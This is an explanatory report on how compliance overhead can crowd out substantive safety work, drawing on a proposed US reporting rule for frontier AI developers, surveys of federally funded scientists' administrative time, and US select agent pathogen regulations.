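# Compliance overhead and safety work: evidence from research grants, clinical trials and frontier AI rules

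## What compliance overhead is and how it can displace safety work

Governments, funders and companies set rules to keep research honest and safe, and following the rules takes time. Some of that time goes into making the work safer. The rest goes into showing somebody else that it is safe, a task that often falls to the people doing the work. Economists and regulators study the time spent on this task under names such as "administrative burden". The same issue now affects the few companies that train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

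A rule proposed in September 2024 shows the problem on a small scale. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the draft in the Federal Register (2024). It would apply to any company that trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computational operations or ran a very large computing cluster. These companies would have to notify BIS every quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. The questions would cover security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and thought at most 15 companies qualified. With 15 companies, that averages 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade body,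 replied that this "vastly underestimates" the work and asked for reports once or twice a year, but gave no estimate of its own.

The two sides disagreed about how many hours compliance takes, but for safety it matters at least as much who spends them. A large company can easily spare eight weeks of a lawyer's time, but if the person who runs its red-team tests spends eight weeks on compliance, the company loses eight weeks of testing.

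### Overhead and safety work

Compliance overhead is the time and money an organisation spends showing that it meets a requirement, beyond what the work itself takes. Substantive safety work directly lowers risk, for example by finding a hazard, fixing it or learning how to prevent it. In the BIS case, running a red-team test is substantive safety work, and writing up the answers for the bureau is overhead.

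Compliance overhead can be worthwhile if it provides assurance value, which is what a requirement yields by detecting problems, deterring misconduct or informing a decision. BIS, for example, wanted to know which models were reliable enough to build into military equipment, and whether any developer had found that its model made biological weapons easier to obtain. Crowding out is the loss of substantive safety work because compliance uses up the scarce people or resources that both need.

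People who complain about compliance usually lump together writing documents, being checked, and doing safety work that a rule compels. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who estimate the effects of new laws, separates them. In its example, a regulation requires a factory to keep a register of its emissions and to stay under a pollution limit. Keeping the register is an "administrative cost", since it doesn't change how the factory runs. Fitting new filters to meet the limit is an "adjustment cost". Inspections and litigation are "enforcement costs". Counting the filters as overhead makes the regulation look wasteful when it is working as intended, and counting the register as safety work overstates how much the factory has done to cut pollution.

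The line between safety work and overhead is harder to draw for AI. Suppose a law requires a developer to test each model for dangerous capabilities and publish a summary. The testing is safety work if the developer learns something from it, but closer to overhead if everyone could have predicted the result and the developer ran the test only because the law required it. What the developer would have done anyway also matters. The European Commission divides administrative costs into "business as usual" costs, which a firm would bear without any law, and "administrative burdens", which it bears only because of the law. If a lab already writes test reports for its own managers, only the extra hours spent making them acceptable to a regulator are overhead.

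### How governments and researchers count the hours

The most direct way to measure compliance overhead is to ask people how they spend their time, as surveys of US scientists with federal grants do. These surveys can capture tasks that officials didn't think to list. But the answers depend on memory and on what each respondent counts as administration, and people annoyed by administrative work may be more likely to respond.

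Officials more often use the Standard Cost Model, which estimates a rule's cost without surveying everyone it affects. In the European Commission's version, they multiply the hourly labour cost (including office overheads) by the hours an administrative task takes, then by the number of businesses and the number of times each does the task in a year. They add up these costs for all new obligations and subtract the cost of any that the law removes.

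If 15 companies report four times a year under the BIS proposal, the bureau's figure of 5,000 hours a year comes to about 83 hours a report. At an assumed $150 an hour, the rule would cost $750,000 a year, or $50,000 per company. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a law paper on how AI could reduce the cost of regulation, estimates that training a model at the 10^26 threshold cost roughly $100 million when the threshold was first proposed in 2023. Each company's annual reporting cost would be one two-thousandth of that.

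By this method the rule costs almost nothing, because each hour is valued at the wage paid for it. If only six people at a company can run a certain kind of test, an hour of their time is worth whatever the test would have found, which may be far more than $150. The European Commission recognises opportunity costs, meaning the value of what a firm gave up, but classes them as indirect costs, outside the Standard Cost Model. A UK government technical annex of October 2025 uses the same model and also leaves out second-order effects such as changes in behaviour. The model leaves out benefits too, which officials must assess separately. Torriti, who reviewed how Britain and the Commission had applied the model, argued that using it in impact assessments may push EU policy towards deregulation.

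The United States has a third method, which produced the BIS figure. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants information from the public must first estimate the "burden hours". The Congressional Research Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024) gives the formula as the number of respondents times responses per year times average hours per response. The Act applies to requests that go to ten or more persons, so a letter to three or four frontier developers might never get an estimate. Agencies may leave out activities that they can show are "usual and customary" for the respondent. This is right in principle, since overhead means extra work, but the agency has to guess what firms would do without the rule.

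The estimates are rough. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 of these information requests at four agencies. Its *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) reports that the agencies mostly worked from existing data and used professional judgement where they had none. One request understated its burden by as much as $270 million because of errors that nobody caught, and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours. The agencies recorded consulting the public beyond the official notice for 113 of the 200 requests, but recorded asking about the hours for only six. The tax agency was an exception and surveyed taxpayers for its two largest requests. Some of the agencies have since tightened their procedures.

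BIS published a total without showing its calculation, and its draft left open what else it might ask. CCIA's complaint may well be right, but neither party offered a measurement. Even a perfect count would not show what the people doing the compliance work would otherwise have done.

### When one more hour of compliance does harm

A simple model puts that missing quantity back. A safety team has H hours. It spends c of them on compliance and the rest, H − c, on substantive safety work. Let f be the risk reduction it gets from safety work and g the risk reduction it gets from compliance, which is the assurance value. The total is

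R(c) = f(H − c) + g(c).

Assume that both kinds of work have diminishing returns, so that the tenth hour achieves less than the first. Moving one more hour into compliance gains g′(c), the value of the next compliance hour, and loses f′(H − c), the value of the last safety hour. The extra hour does harm when

g′(c) < f′(H − c),

and the best split is where the two are equal.

Take a team with 500 hours a week, about a dozen people. Let f be twice the square root of the safety hours and g the square root of the compliance hours, in arbitrary units of risk reduction. (Nobody has measured these curves for a real safety team. The square root is just a convenient shape with diminishing returns.)

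| Compliance hours | Safety hours | From safety work | From compliance | Total | Effect of one more compliance hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 44.7 | 0 | 44.7 | large gain |
| 16 | 484 | 44.0 | 4.0 | 48.0 | +0.080 |
| 100 | 400 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 180 | 320 | 35.8 | 13.4 | 49.2 | −0.019 |
| 250 | 250 | 31.6 | 15.8 | 47.4 | −0.032 |
| 320 | 180 | 26.8 | 17.9 | 44.7 | −0.047 |
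| 400 | 100 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | −0.075 |

Risk reduction is greatest when the team spends 100 hours, a fifth of its time, on compliance. At 180 hours it still spends far more time on safety work than on compliance, but overhead is already too high, because each hour past 100 displaces safety work that would have reduced risk more. People tend to check first whether overhead exceeds safety work, which happens only above 250 hours. That test can also indicate a problem where there is none. If the two curves are swapped, so that compliance is the more productive activity, the best split is 400 hours of compliance and 100 of safety work. That could describe a team that has already found the main hazards and still has to convince others to believe its findings and act on them.

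The table also shows that a rule can be too heavy and still be better than no rule. Between 100 and 320 hours, each additional hour does harm, but the team is still better off than it would be with no compliance at all. Scrapping the whole requirement would be an improvement only beyond 320 hours. Showing that the last form was a waste of time is therefore a reason to drop that form, but the case for scrapping the whole requirement would need much more evidence.

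The model holds H fixed, but a rich company can hire, and BIS accurately described the companies it had in mind as "well-resourced technology companies". Suppose a rule demands 180 hours of paperwork a week. If the company recruits people who can do all of it, safety work goes back up to 500 hours and the total rises from 49.2 to 58.1. If the recruits can draft but have to get the facts from the people who ran the tests, so that half of the 180 hours still falls on the original team, the total is 53.9 and some crowding out remains. If the company can't hire anyone able to do the paperwork, the total stays at 49.2 however much money it has.

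AI agents could do some of the work that recruits do. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lists filing transparency reports, tracking legal changes and corresponding with regulators among the tasks they can do. It excludes red-teaming that needs human testers and waiting periods fixed by law, which extra labour can't shorten. In the model, automating paperwork lowers c and leaves g the same, provided that the assurance value didn't come from a person thinking the document through.

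### Why measured work drives out unmeasured work

People respond to what their superiors reward as well as to the rule itself, so the team can end up spending more hours on compliance than the rule formally requires. The standard treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which models an agent, such as an employee, working for a principal, such as an employer, who cannot see everything the agent does. Earlier models mostly gave the agent one task, while this one includes several, some easy to measure and some not.

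Their leading example is paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Scores measure basic skills fairly well and curiosity or creative thinking badly, so a teacher with money riding on the scores has reason to spend less time on the rest. (They mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to pupils to improve a performance rating.)

The argument rests on the agent's limited attention. If an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another, the agent will spend the next hour on whichever task pays more. A principal who wants both tasks done must therefore reward them equally at the margin. If one task can't be measured, the principal can't reward it, so the reward for the measured task has to be zero too. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a builder renovating a house, where the owner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. If the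 job is worthless without any attention to detail, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time.

When the two tasks compete less completely, the best reward for the measured task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The C terms describe how the agent's cost of effort rises, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. In the numerator, C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. With B₁ set to 1, if the unmeasured task is worth three times as much and each measured hour displaces half an hour of it, the numerator is 1 − 3 × 0.5, or −0.5, and the principal should if anything discourage the measured task. If displacement is one-for-one,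 this is the same condition as in the previous section, with documents as the measured task and safety work as the unmeasured one.

C₁₂ could also have the opposite sign. If keeping good records makes the safety work easier, the two tasks help each other and rewarding the records becomes more worthwhile. Whether a given document does this is an empirical question. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from electronics sales forces and fast-food chains, where the pattern of pay fits their predictions. This gives some reason to trust the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a safety team.

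Their suggested remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one person's job and the rest in another's. For a safety team, that would mean having compliance staff do the paperwork and not judging researchers by it. Like hiring, this helps only to the extent that someone who didn't do the research can do the writing.

### The case that checks create the safety work

The analysis above assumes that an hour freed from compliance goes to safety work, but it might go to product development instead. If k is the share of each freed hour that would go to safety work, the condition for harm becomes g′(c) < k·f′(k(H − c)), which is harder to meet when k is small. In the example, lowering k from 1 to one half raises the best level of compliance from 100 hours to about 167. If k is zero, compliance displaces no safety work, and any compliance hour with some assurance value is a gain.

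Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly make an assumption of this kind. In their model, teachers teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay, and workers enjoy working up to a point. A fixed wage is the best contract only because people still do useful work under it. If they didn't, removing the reward for measured work would leave the employer with neither measured nor unmeasured work.

Their theory can therefore support arguments for regulation as well as against it. At a company that sells AI models, revenue and release dates are measured and strongly rewarded, while safety is hard to measure. The theory predicts that safety will be neglected there even if regulators require no paperwork. They note that an agent puts more effort into a neglected task when someone either rewards it or weakens the rewards for competing tasks. Mandatory reporting attempts to reward safety work. A rule that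 forbids release until the developer has finished certain tests weakens the reward for speed, because the developer no longer gains by rushing.

The wording of a rule can therefore affect how much safety testing a developer does. BIS's draft asked for the results of any relevant red-team testing a company had done, so a company that tested less would have had less to write up. If a rule instead names the tests a developer must run, the developer can't reduce its paperwork by skipping them, but the rule could lead it to run no others.

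## US federal research grants: how much researcher time administration takes

The US government paid for about $42 billion of university research in 2018 (Mosley, Forsberg and Ngo, *Reducing Administrative Burden in Federal Research Grants to Universities*, 2020). Scientists who receive this money must account for what they spend, protect the patients and animals they study, declare their financial interests and report their progress. The Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of federal agencies and universities that meets under the National Academies to reduce this kind of work, has asked scientists three times since 2005 how much of their research time administration takes. The average answers were 42%, 42% and 44%.

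### The three surveys

The partnership sent out its first survey in the autumn of 2005. It approached 99 member institutions, and 73 took part (Rockwell, 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*). Those 73 identified 23,325 full-time faculty members who led or co-led a federal grant, and 6,081 of them (26%) sent valid replies. Some universities did not take part because their ethics boards could not finish reviewing the survey in time.

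The second survey ran from January to March 2012 and went to 53,428 principal investigators, the scientists who lead grants, at 111 institutions. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports that 14,040 people, again 26%, got past the opening questions. The analysis covers the 13,453 who remained after postdocs and part-time staff were removed.

The third survey, in 2018, produced the 44% figure. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) gives it as 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week, up from 42.3% in both earlier surveys.

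In 2012 the researchers asked each scientist to divide the time spent on federally funded research among five categories. The table gives the average answers, with the categories worded roughly as respondents saw them.

| Category | Activities | Share of federal research time |
|---|---|---|
| Active research | Reading, designing studies, running experiments, analysing data, publishing | 57.7% |
| Proposal preparation | Writing and submitting proposals, preparing budgets | 15.4% |
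| Pre-award administration | Applying for approvals, developing protocols, drafting security plans | 5.7% |
| Post-award administration | Buying supplies, supervising budgets, managing staff, complying with regulations | 13.6% |
| Report preparation | Writing and submitting progress and final reports | 7.6% |

(A chart in the same document gives 6.7% for both pre-award administration and reports. The totals in Schneider's slides, *Results of the 2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (2013), match the table.)

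The 42% is a share of the time spent on federal research, not of the whole working week. In 2012 the average respondent spent half of the working week on research and 73% of that on federal projects. Multiplying the three figures gives about 15% of the week for federal administration. The 12 hours in the 2018 result are hard to reconcile with this. If the 2018 respondents divided their weeks as the 2012 ones did, 12 hours would imply a working week of about 75 hours. Professors work long hours, but at least one of these estimates is probably imprecise.

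### Which tasks weighed most

Proposals took the most time. Proposals and reports together took nearly a quarter of federal research time, not counting ethics reviews or audits. In their comments, more than 400 respondents named proposals as their most frustrating duty and more than 600 named reports. Schneider's summary of the complaints about reports includes "routine, redundant, detailed interim reports that no one reads".

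The 2012 survey also listed 23 administrative responsibilities, and the average scientist had between eight and nine of them. The most common, which at least 80% of respondents had, were managing a grant's finances, managing its staff, and effort reporting, in which researchers certify how much of their working time went to each federal project. Fewer researchers had the most time-consuming responsibilities. Almost 80% of those who needed approval from an animal care committee said that it took substantial time from research, as did about 70% of those who needed approval from an institutional review board, the ethics panel for research on people. Fewer than 20% said the same of conflict-of-interest rules.

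It would be easy to conclude that protecting patients and animals accounts for most of the 42%. Schneider and colleagues sorted respondents by the responsibilities they carried, and the pattern points elsewhere:

| Responsibilities | Share of respondents | Research time spent on requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively few | 6% | 31% |
| Finances, staff and effort reporting only | 27% | 40% |
| Those three plus one further area, such as human subjects or animals | 42% | 43% |
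| Two or more further areas, or national security rules | 25% | 46% |

The rows cover different researchers with different grants, so the differences between them aren't clean estimates of how much time each set of rules takes. Still, an ethics protocol can be a scientist's most burdensome administrative task and add only a few percentage points to the total. Most of the 42% seems to come from applying for money, accounting for it and running a laboratory.

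Respondents thought skilled assistants could take over only part of this work. The median estimate in 2012 was 27% of administrative time, which would cut administration's share from 42% to about 31%. A quarter of respondents expected to save a tenth or less. Rockwell reports that in 2005 faculty got the least help with the tasks closest to the research itself, such as progress reports and the protocols for human and animal subjects. They needed trained project managers who knew the field, and 75% of faculty would have paid for them out of their grants if the rules had allowed it. Online systems had made delegation harder, because many required the lead scientist to log in personally and enter routine information that an assistant used to handle.

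### What the 42% can and cannot support

Every number above is an estimate from memory by someone who chose to answer. About three quarters of the people invited to the first two surveys did not. The University of North Dakota's *Faculty may be asked to fill out FDP faculty workload survey* (2012) encouraged scientists there to reply because the FDP needed their input to make research administration more efficient. Such an invitation appeals most to people who are fed up with research administration. But the most overloaded scientists may not have had half an hour for a questionnaire. If the scientists who didn't reply spent 30% of their time on administration, the true average in 2012 was about 33%. The researchers also posted letters to a random 5,000 of the scientists they emailed, to see whether the form of invitation changed the answers, but that can't show what people who ignored both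 would have said.

The agreement between the first two surveys is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Rockwell, the 2005 figure left out the writing of new grant applications, which the 2012 survey counted. If so, other administrative work fell from 42% of researchers' time in 2005 to about 32% in 2012, once proposal writing is subtracted from the total. That is hard to believe, because most 2012 respondents said their administrative work had grown. The 2005 respondents probably counted proposals anyway, since they put 22.6% of their time under "pre-award activities", close to the 21.1% that proposals and pre-award administration together took in 2012.

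Schneider and colleagues expected an increase since 2005 but reported none, which counts in the surveys' favour because the result did not simply confirm their beliefs. The two-point rise in 2018 is statistically significant, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain it, though the mix of people who answered may also have changed. At Virginia Commonwealth University, 92 scientists replied and averaged 44.6%. Leonard (2020), in a presentation about the university titled *Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP)*, asked whether such a figure was representative and what a good number would be. The surveys can't answer either question, but they do support the claim that the scientists who answered spent a large part of their federal research time on other tasks, and that this part did not shrink between 2005 and 2018.

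Much of that time is not compliance overhead, since a laboratory with no government money would still buy equipment and supervise staff. On a five-point scale of time taken from research, respondents in 2012 gave managing personnel 3.55, about the same as preparing a new animal protocol (3.62) and well above filling in their own effort reports (2.66). Proposals are also only partly overhead, because writing one forces a scientist to work out the study, and Schneider and colleagues accept that some of this work may contribute to the research. Excluding proposals and post-award administration leaves 13%, for approvals and reports. Both excluded categories contain some overhead, so the true figure probably lies between 13% and 42%, and the surveys can't narrow that range much.

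They also do not show how much research the administration displaced. The best evidence on that comes from an FDP survey in the 1990s, taken after universities and agencies had negotiated more flexible grant rules. More than 2,500 faculty members replied and indicated that the new rules had saved them significant time. They put 90% of the saved time into scholarly work, and 73% of that directly into research, so about two thirds of each freed hour went to research. This share is *k* in the previous section's model, and it was high for these scientists. But comments from some of them suggested that other administrative duties would take up much of the time saved.

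The FDP surveys also don't measure the benefits of the rules. They collected hours and opinions but didn't count the frauds, injuries or wasted grants that the paperwork prevented. Rockwell, who argues for less administration, acknowledges that disasters can follow when carelessness or malice compromises a project's safety or ethics. Many respondents in 2012 doubted that the requirements were worth the burden, but scientists see the hours they spend on an animal protocol and seldom see the mistakes it prevents. Rockwell cites an estimate that the 2005 respondents' administrative time cost $97 million in salaries, or about $16,000 each, but the surveys don't show how much of that was wasted.

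### Why the burden outlasted the reforms

Each federal agency that funds research writes its own rules, and few officials have reason to care about the combined burden. A new form gives the agency something it wants and may take each scientist only a few hours, but the requirements accumulate into what Rockwell calls "the death of a thousand cuts". The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) describes scientists who submit the same personal information through several websites in several formats, and animal researchers who answer to two regulators whose requirements sometimes conflict. Among respondents to the 2012 survey who dealt with more than one agency, about half said that the differences took substantial time.

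Universities add to the administrative burden. Rockwell blames audits and the fear of them, because an auditor can fault a university for doing too little paperwork but rarely for doing too much, so many universities interpret federal rules in the strictest way. Masucci's list of causes of the growing burden includes "compliance with rules easier to measure than success of research endeavors", which is close to the mechanism Holmstrom and Milgrom described for employees with several tasks.

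Mosley and colleagues explain that the government has capped its reimbursement rate for universities' administrative costs at 26% since 1991, and that it added 110 requirements between then and 2018. A university that has reached the cap gets no further reimbursement when a new rule is added, so it must hire staff with its own money or leave the work to the scientists. Mosley and colleagues, who write as university administrators and so have an interest in the issue, estimate that universities contributed $7 billion of their own money between 2010 and 2017.

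Reforms saved time, but new requirements used up most of it. Of the research rules and policies the government has adopted or substantially changed since 1991, 62% date from 2014 to 2024. Some of these concern research security. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 introduced broad disclosure requirements, and it required institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run programmes on cybersecurity, travel and training.

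In 2016 the National Academies recommended a Research Policy Board, in which agencies and universities would work out common rules and take responsibility for the total administrative load on researchers. The 21st Century Cures Act of that year required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules, to set up the board within a year. OMB never did. Mosley and colleagues were still asking for the board in 2020, and the legal authority for it expired in September 2021.

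It is hard to know how much the board would have achieved, since it could have made recommendations but not forced an agency to drop a form. Some agencies have also avoided existing review. The Departments of Energy and Defense issued their criteria for judging researchers' foreign ties as internal policies, so the criteria skipped OMB's regulatory review and public comment.

Common rules across agencies would not reduce every administrative burden. In 2005 the average burden rating for progress reports was nearly the same for every agency and type of university, so the burden did not come from one agency's badly designed form. The burden of ethics review, however, varied widely between universities. Some may have found a quicker way to do it, or they may have done less risky research. Nobody could follow this up, because the researchers had promised to keep institutions anonymous to protect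 faculty from retaliation.

### The 2025 options

The National Academies committee had four months to write its 2025 report, which offers 53 options, most with arguments for and against, instead of a list of recommendations. The options follow three principles. Agencies should harmonise their requirements, even if each has to give up some detail it would like. The strictness of a rule should match the risk, which is also a central idea in the debates over monitoring clinical trials and regulating work on pathogens. Technology should take over routine compliance.

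Ethics boards already apply a version of the second principle when they sort studies into exempt, expedited and full review according to the risk to participants. The committee would have agencies do something similar for small financial transactions and low-risk research. It acknowledges that this would probably mean managing some risks less closely than now.

One option is to cut the time spent on proposals, the largest item in the 2012 survey. Every agency would first ask for a letter of intent, five to seven pages on the scientific merit, and invite full proposals only from applicants whom reviewers judged likely to win. This would save time because most full proposals fail. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 20% in 2024 and the National Science Foundation funded 26%. Mosley and colleagues say that a proposal typically takes 38 days to prepare, so at the Foundation's 2018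 success rate of 24%, scientists spent about 158 days for every grant they won.

If the letter takes a quarter of the 38 days and reviewers invite twice as many applicants as they can fund (both figures are assumptions), a hundred applicants would spend about 2,300 days instead of 3,800, a saving of nearly 40%. But the committee expects more appeals from applicants who fail at the first stage and possibly a longer wait for the money. It also notes that many people have proposed the idea but not all agencies have adopted it, which suggests obstacles that a better argument won't remove.

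Another option needs no new law. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, agencies must renew approval of their forms every three years with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), OMB's regulatory branch. OIRA could refuse approval until an agency removes duplication. But it depends on universities to point out the duplication, and approval can already take six to nine months, which the committee says has often turned the process into box-checking.

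To fill the gap left by the missing board, the committee suggests either asking Congress to authorise it again or creating a permanent career post in OMB to coordinate research rules across agencies. The post would not need Congress's approval, but agencies would have to cooperate voluntarily. The committee also suggests letting the FDP test new procedures at volunteer universities first. Small institutions may lack the staff to take part, so the trials would mostly show what works at rich ones.

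Some savings would weaken oversight. Relaxing the accounting rules for grants, for example, could make it harder for agencies to notice financial irregularities. The committee mentions this drawback but does not quantify it.

The committee acknowledges that it is proposing its options while the federal workforce is shrinking, that many of them need time and money up front, and that OIRA already appears short of staff. It argues that simpler rules would eventually reduce the agencies' own work. That may be true, but someone has to simplify the rules first, which takes more skill than deleting them. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to repeal at least ten existing rules or guidance documents for each new one. An agency can meet that target by repealing ten documents that nobody uses, but merging several agencies' definitions of a "significant" financial interest takes staff who know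 why each definition exists.

By the time the committee reported, agencies had adopted a few of the older proposals. NIH had simplified its peer review for 2025 applications. Four large funders had endorsed a single condensed course on research security, and the FDP had helped NIH build an online system that produces the short CVs agencies ask for. The 2016 report had recommended letting studies at several sites use one ethics board. Agencies required it instead, and the committee found that the requirement had created new problems.

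Simplification can come with a new burden, as it did with data management plans. Until 2023, NIH required a data-sharing plan only from projects that cost at least $500,000 a year. It then extended the requirement to every project it funds and worked with the FDP on templates to make the plans quicker to write. In a 2022 survey by the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, institutions with more than $100 million a year in federal research funds estimated that the new policy would cost them nearly $1.4 million a year each. Smaller institutions estimated just over $1 million each, a far heavier burden for their size.

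## US rules on dangerous pathogens and biodefence research

Grant paperwork mostly protects public money, whereas the US rules on dangerous pathogens are meant to prevent disease and death. Much of the research they govern has the same aim, and scientists often need the live organism to develop vaccines, drugs and tests against it. The time scientists spend on these rules may keep a pathogen away from someone who would misuse it, but it may also delay a defence against that pathogen.

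### What the rules require

In the autumn of 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, causing 22 cases of the disease and five deaths. The government had introduced a rule on dangerous microbes in 1997, after Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to buy three vials of plague bacteria. But the rule covered only laboratories that sent or received "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official list. Laboratories that had kept old stocks without sending or receiving any had never had to register, so when the FBI asked which laboratories held anthrax, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could probably give only a partial answer. Morse, one of the CDC officials who designed the 1997 rule, tells this history in *Pathogen Security* (2015).

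Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 closed the gap. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Agriculture Department, now oversees nearly everyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent. A laboratory's application must list its agents, rooms, planned work and every person who will have access. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which the laboratory must renew at least every three years. The FBI checks each person's records for disqualifications such as a serious criminal conviction or a dishonourable military discharge. The laboratory must also keep an inventory, get approval before each transfer, and immediately report any theft, loss or accidental release.

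The FBI later identified the sender of the letters as Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute for 30 years. He died in 2008, before any trial. A records check would probably not have excluded him, so in 2012 the programme added requirements for the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, list the main ones: three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm, guards or police who can arrive within 15 minutes, and continuing assessment of each person's suitability, including reports from colleagues. Laboratories told them that the checks could cost more than $2,000 a person.

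### Papers per research dollar

The best-known attempt to measure how much the laws hindered science is a 2010 paper by Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, leaving out types that the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and divided the count by federal research funding. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a comparison. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, as Morse reports them, and the other columns are calculated by division.

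| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that the cost of select agent research had risen two- to fivefold. But research on *Klebsiella*, which the select agent rules don't cover, also became more expensive. If the same general pressures raised costs equally for all three organisms, dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

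Even those figures probably overstate the rules' effect on research output. The government spent far more on biodefence after the letters, and papers appear years after the money. If funding rose fivefold overnight, every paper took three years to appear and nothing else changed, the field would produce about 12 papers per million dollars over the next eight years instead of 17. Delay can therefore explain part of the fall in anthrax papers per million dollars, but not a fall to 3. The new money may also have paid for more expensive science. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research each grant funded, or the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can't correct for these effects unless its funding grew and changed in the same way, which seems unlikely.

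Another reason for caution is that the cost per paper rose much more for anthrax than for Ebola, although the same laws covered both. The rules may have changed less for Ebola laboratories, which already worked under maximum containment. Or anthrax may have attracted more of the new money, and more projects that produced few papers, because it was the weapon actually used. The published ratios fit either explanation.

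Two strains of the same species allow a closer comparison. According to the National Academies' *Research with Select Agents and Toxins* (2016), an analysis of one listed and one unlisted anthrax strain showed significantly more papers on the unlisted one. But scientists may prefer a safer strain for reasons unrelated to paperwork.

Interviews give better evidence that the rules slowed work, although they can't show by how much. According to *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said that some researchers reported their work took twice as long and that research money was being spent on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army institute, said she got clearance for a containment laboratory in about a month in 1998, but new staff now waited six to nine months. Some of that delay came from the Army's additional rules. In a survey in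 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades.

After 2002, more institutions took part in the research and they collaborated more. Joint papers between US and foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They decreased for anthrax, but the decrease was in work that did not need live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should have had the least effect. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited international collaboration, which is a stronger claim than this mixed evidence supports. Many new scientists entered the field and many soon left, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some may have been graduate students who left after finishing their degrees.

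The number of papers is also a poor measure of protection. A trial of an anthrax vaccine in monkeys might cost as much as a dozen laboratory studies and produce only one paper, yet matter far more in an attack. The study supports the claim that the rules made this research slower and more expensive, but the size of the effect is unknown and probably well below fivefold. The study also does not show how many vaccines or treatments were delayed.

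### What screening and inspections found

According to its annual results, the Federal Select Agent Program approved people for access 4,210 times in 2024 and refused 18 people after FBI checks. The most common reason for refusal, in seven cases, was unlawful immigration status. Nothing indicates that any of the 18 planned harm, though the programme might never learn that it had turned away a would-be attacker. Staff carried out 196 inspections. They suspended or revoked no registrations, put one laboratory on a voluntary plan to correct serious problems, and referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation.

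Inspections in 2025 produced two findings that required immediate action, according to the *Publication of the 2025 FSAP Inspection Report Processing Annual Summary* from APHIS, the Agriculture Department's half of the programme. Serious findings are therefore rare. This could be because laboratories are careful when they expect inspections, or because they would be careful anyway.

Laboratories in the programme reported 273 releases in 2024, which include any exposure of a worker, and none led to illness. Since the programme began in 2003, no laboratory worker is recorded as having died from this work, and there has been no known illness among the public. Before the laws, no one had to report releases from all these laboratories, so the improvement is hard to measure. But reporting an exposure lets a doctor treat the worker early and lets the laboratory fix its procedure, which is a benefit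 whether or not anyone ever steals a pathogen.

Two failures show the limits of the system. At Texas A&M University, a researcher without approval to work with select agents caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a contaminated animal chamber in an approved laboratory. In 2015 it emerged that Defense Department laboratories had shipped supposedly dead anthrax samples that may have contained live spores. The rules exempted dead agents but did not specify how to confirm that they were dead. Since 2017 laboratories have had to validate their killing procedure and test that it worked.

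The 2017 rule requires laboratories to check that a method kills the spores, which lowers risk directly, but it also creates overhead. Its requirement for in-house data led laboratories to repeat experiments on procedures they already used, even though the rule did not explicitly ask them to. Some of those repeats may have found problems, but no one seems to have counted how many did.

### Why prevented misuse is hard to count

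Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases and none of theft. The one confirmed loss, among 3,412 transfers, was a shipment that the FBI concluded a commercial carrier had destroyed. Laboratories again reported no thefts in 2024. The absence of reports can't prove that no thefts happened, because a thief can take a few cells from a vial and grow more, leaving the vial apparently untouched. The National Academies committee concluded that accounting for every vial would not prevent such a theft.

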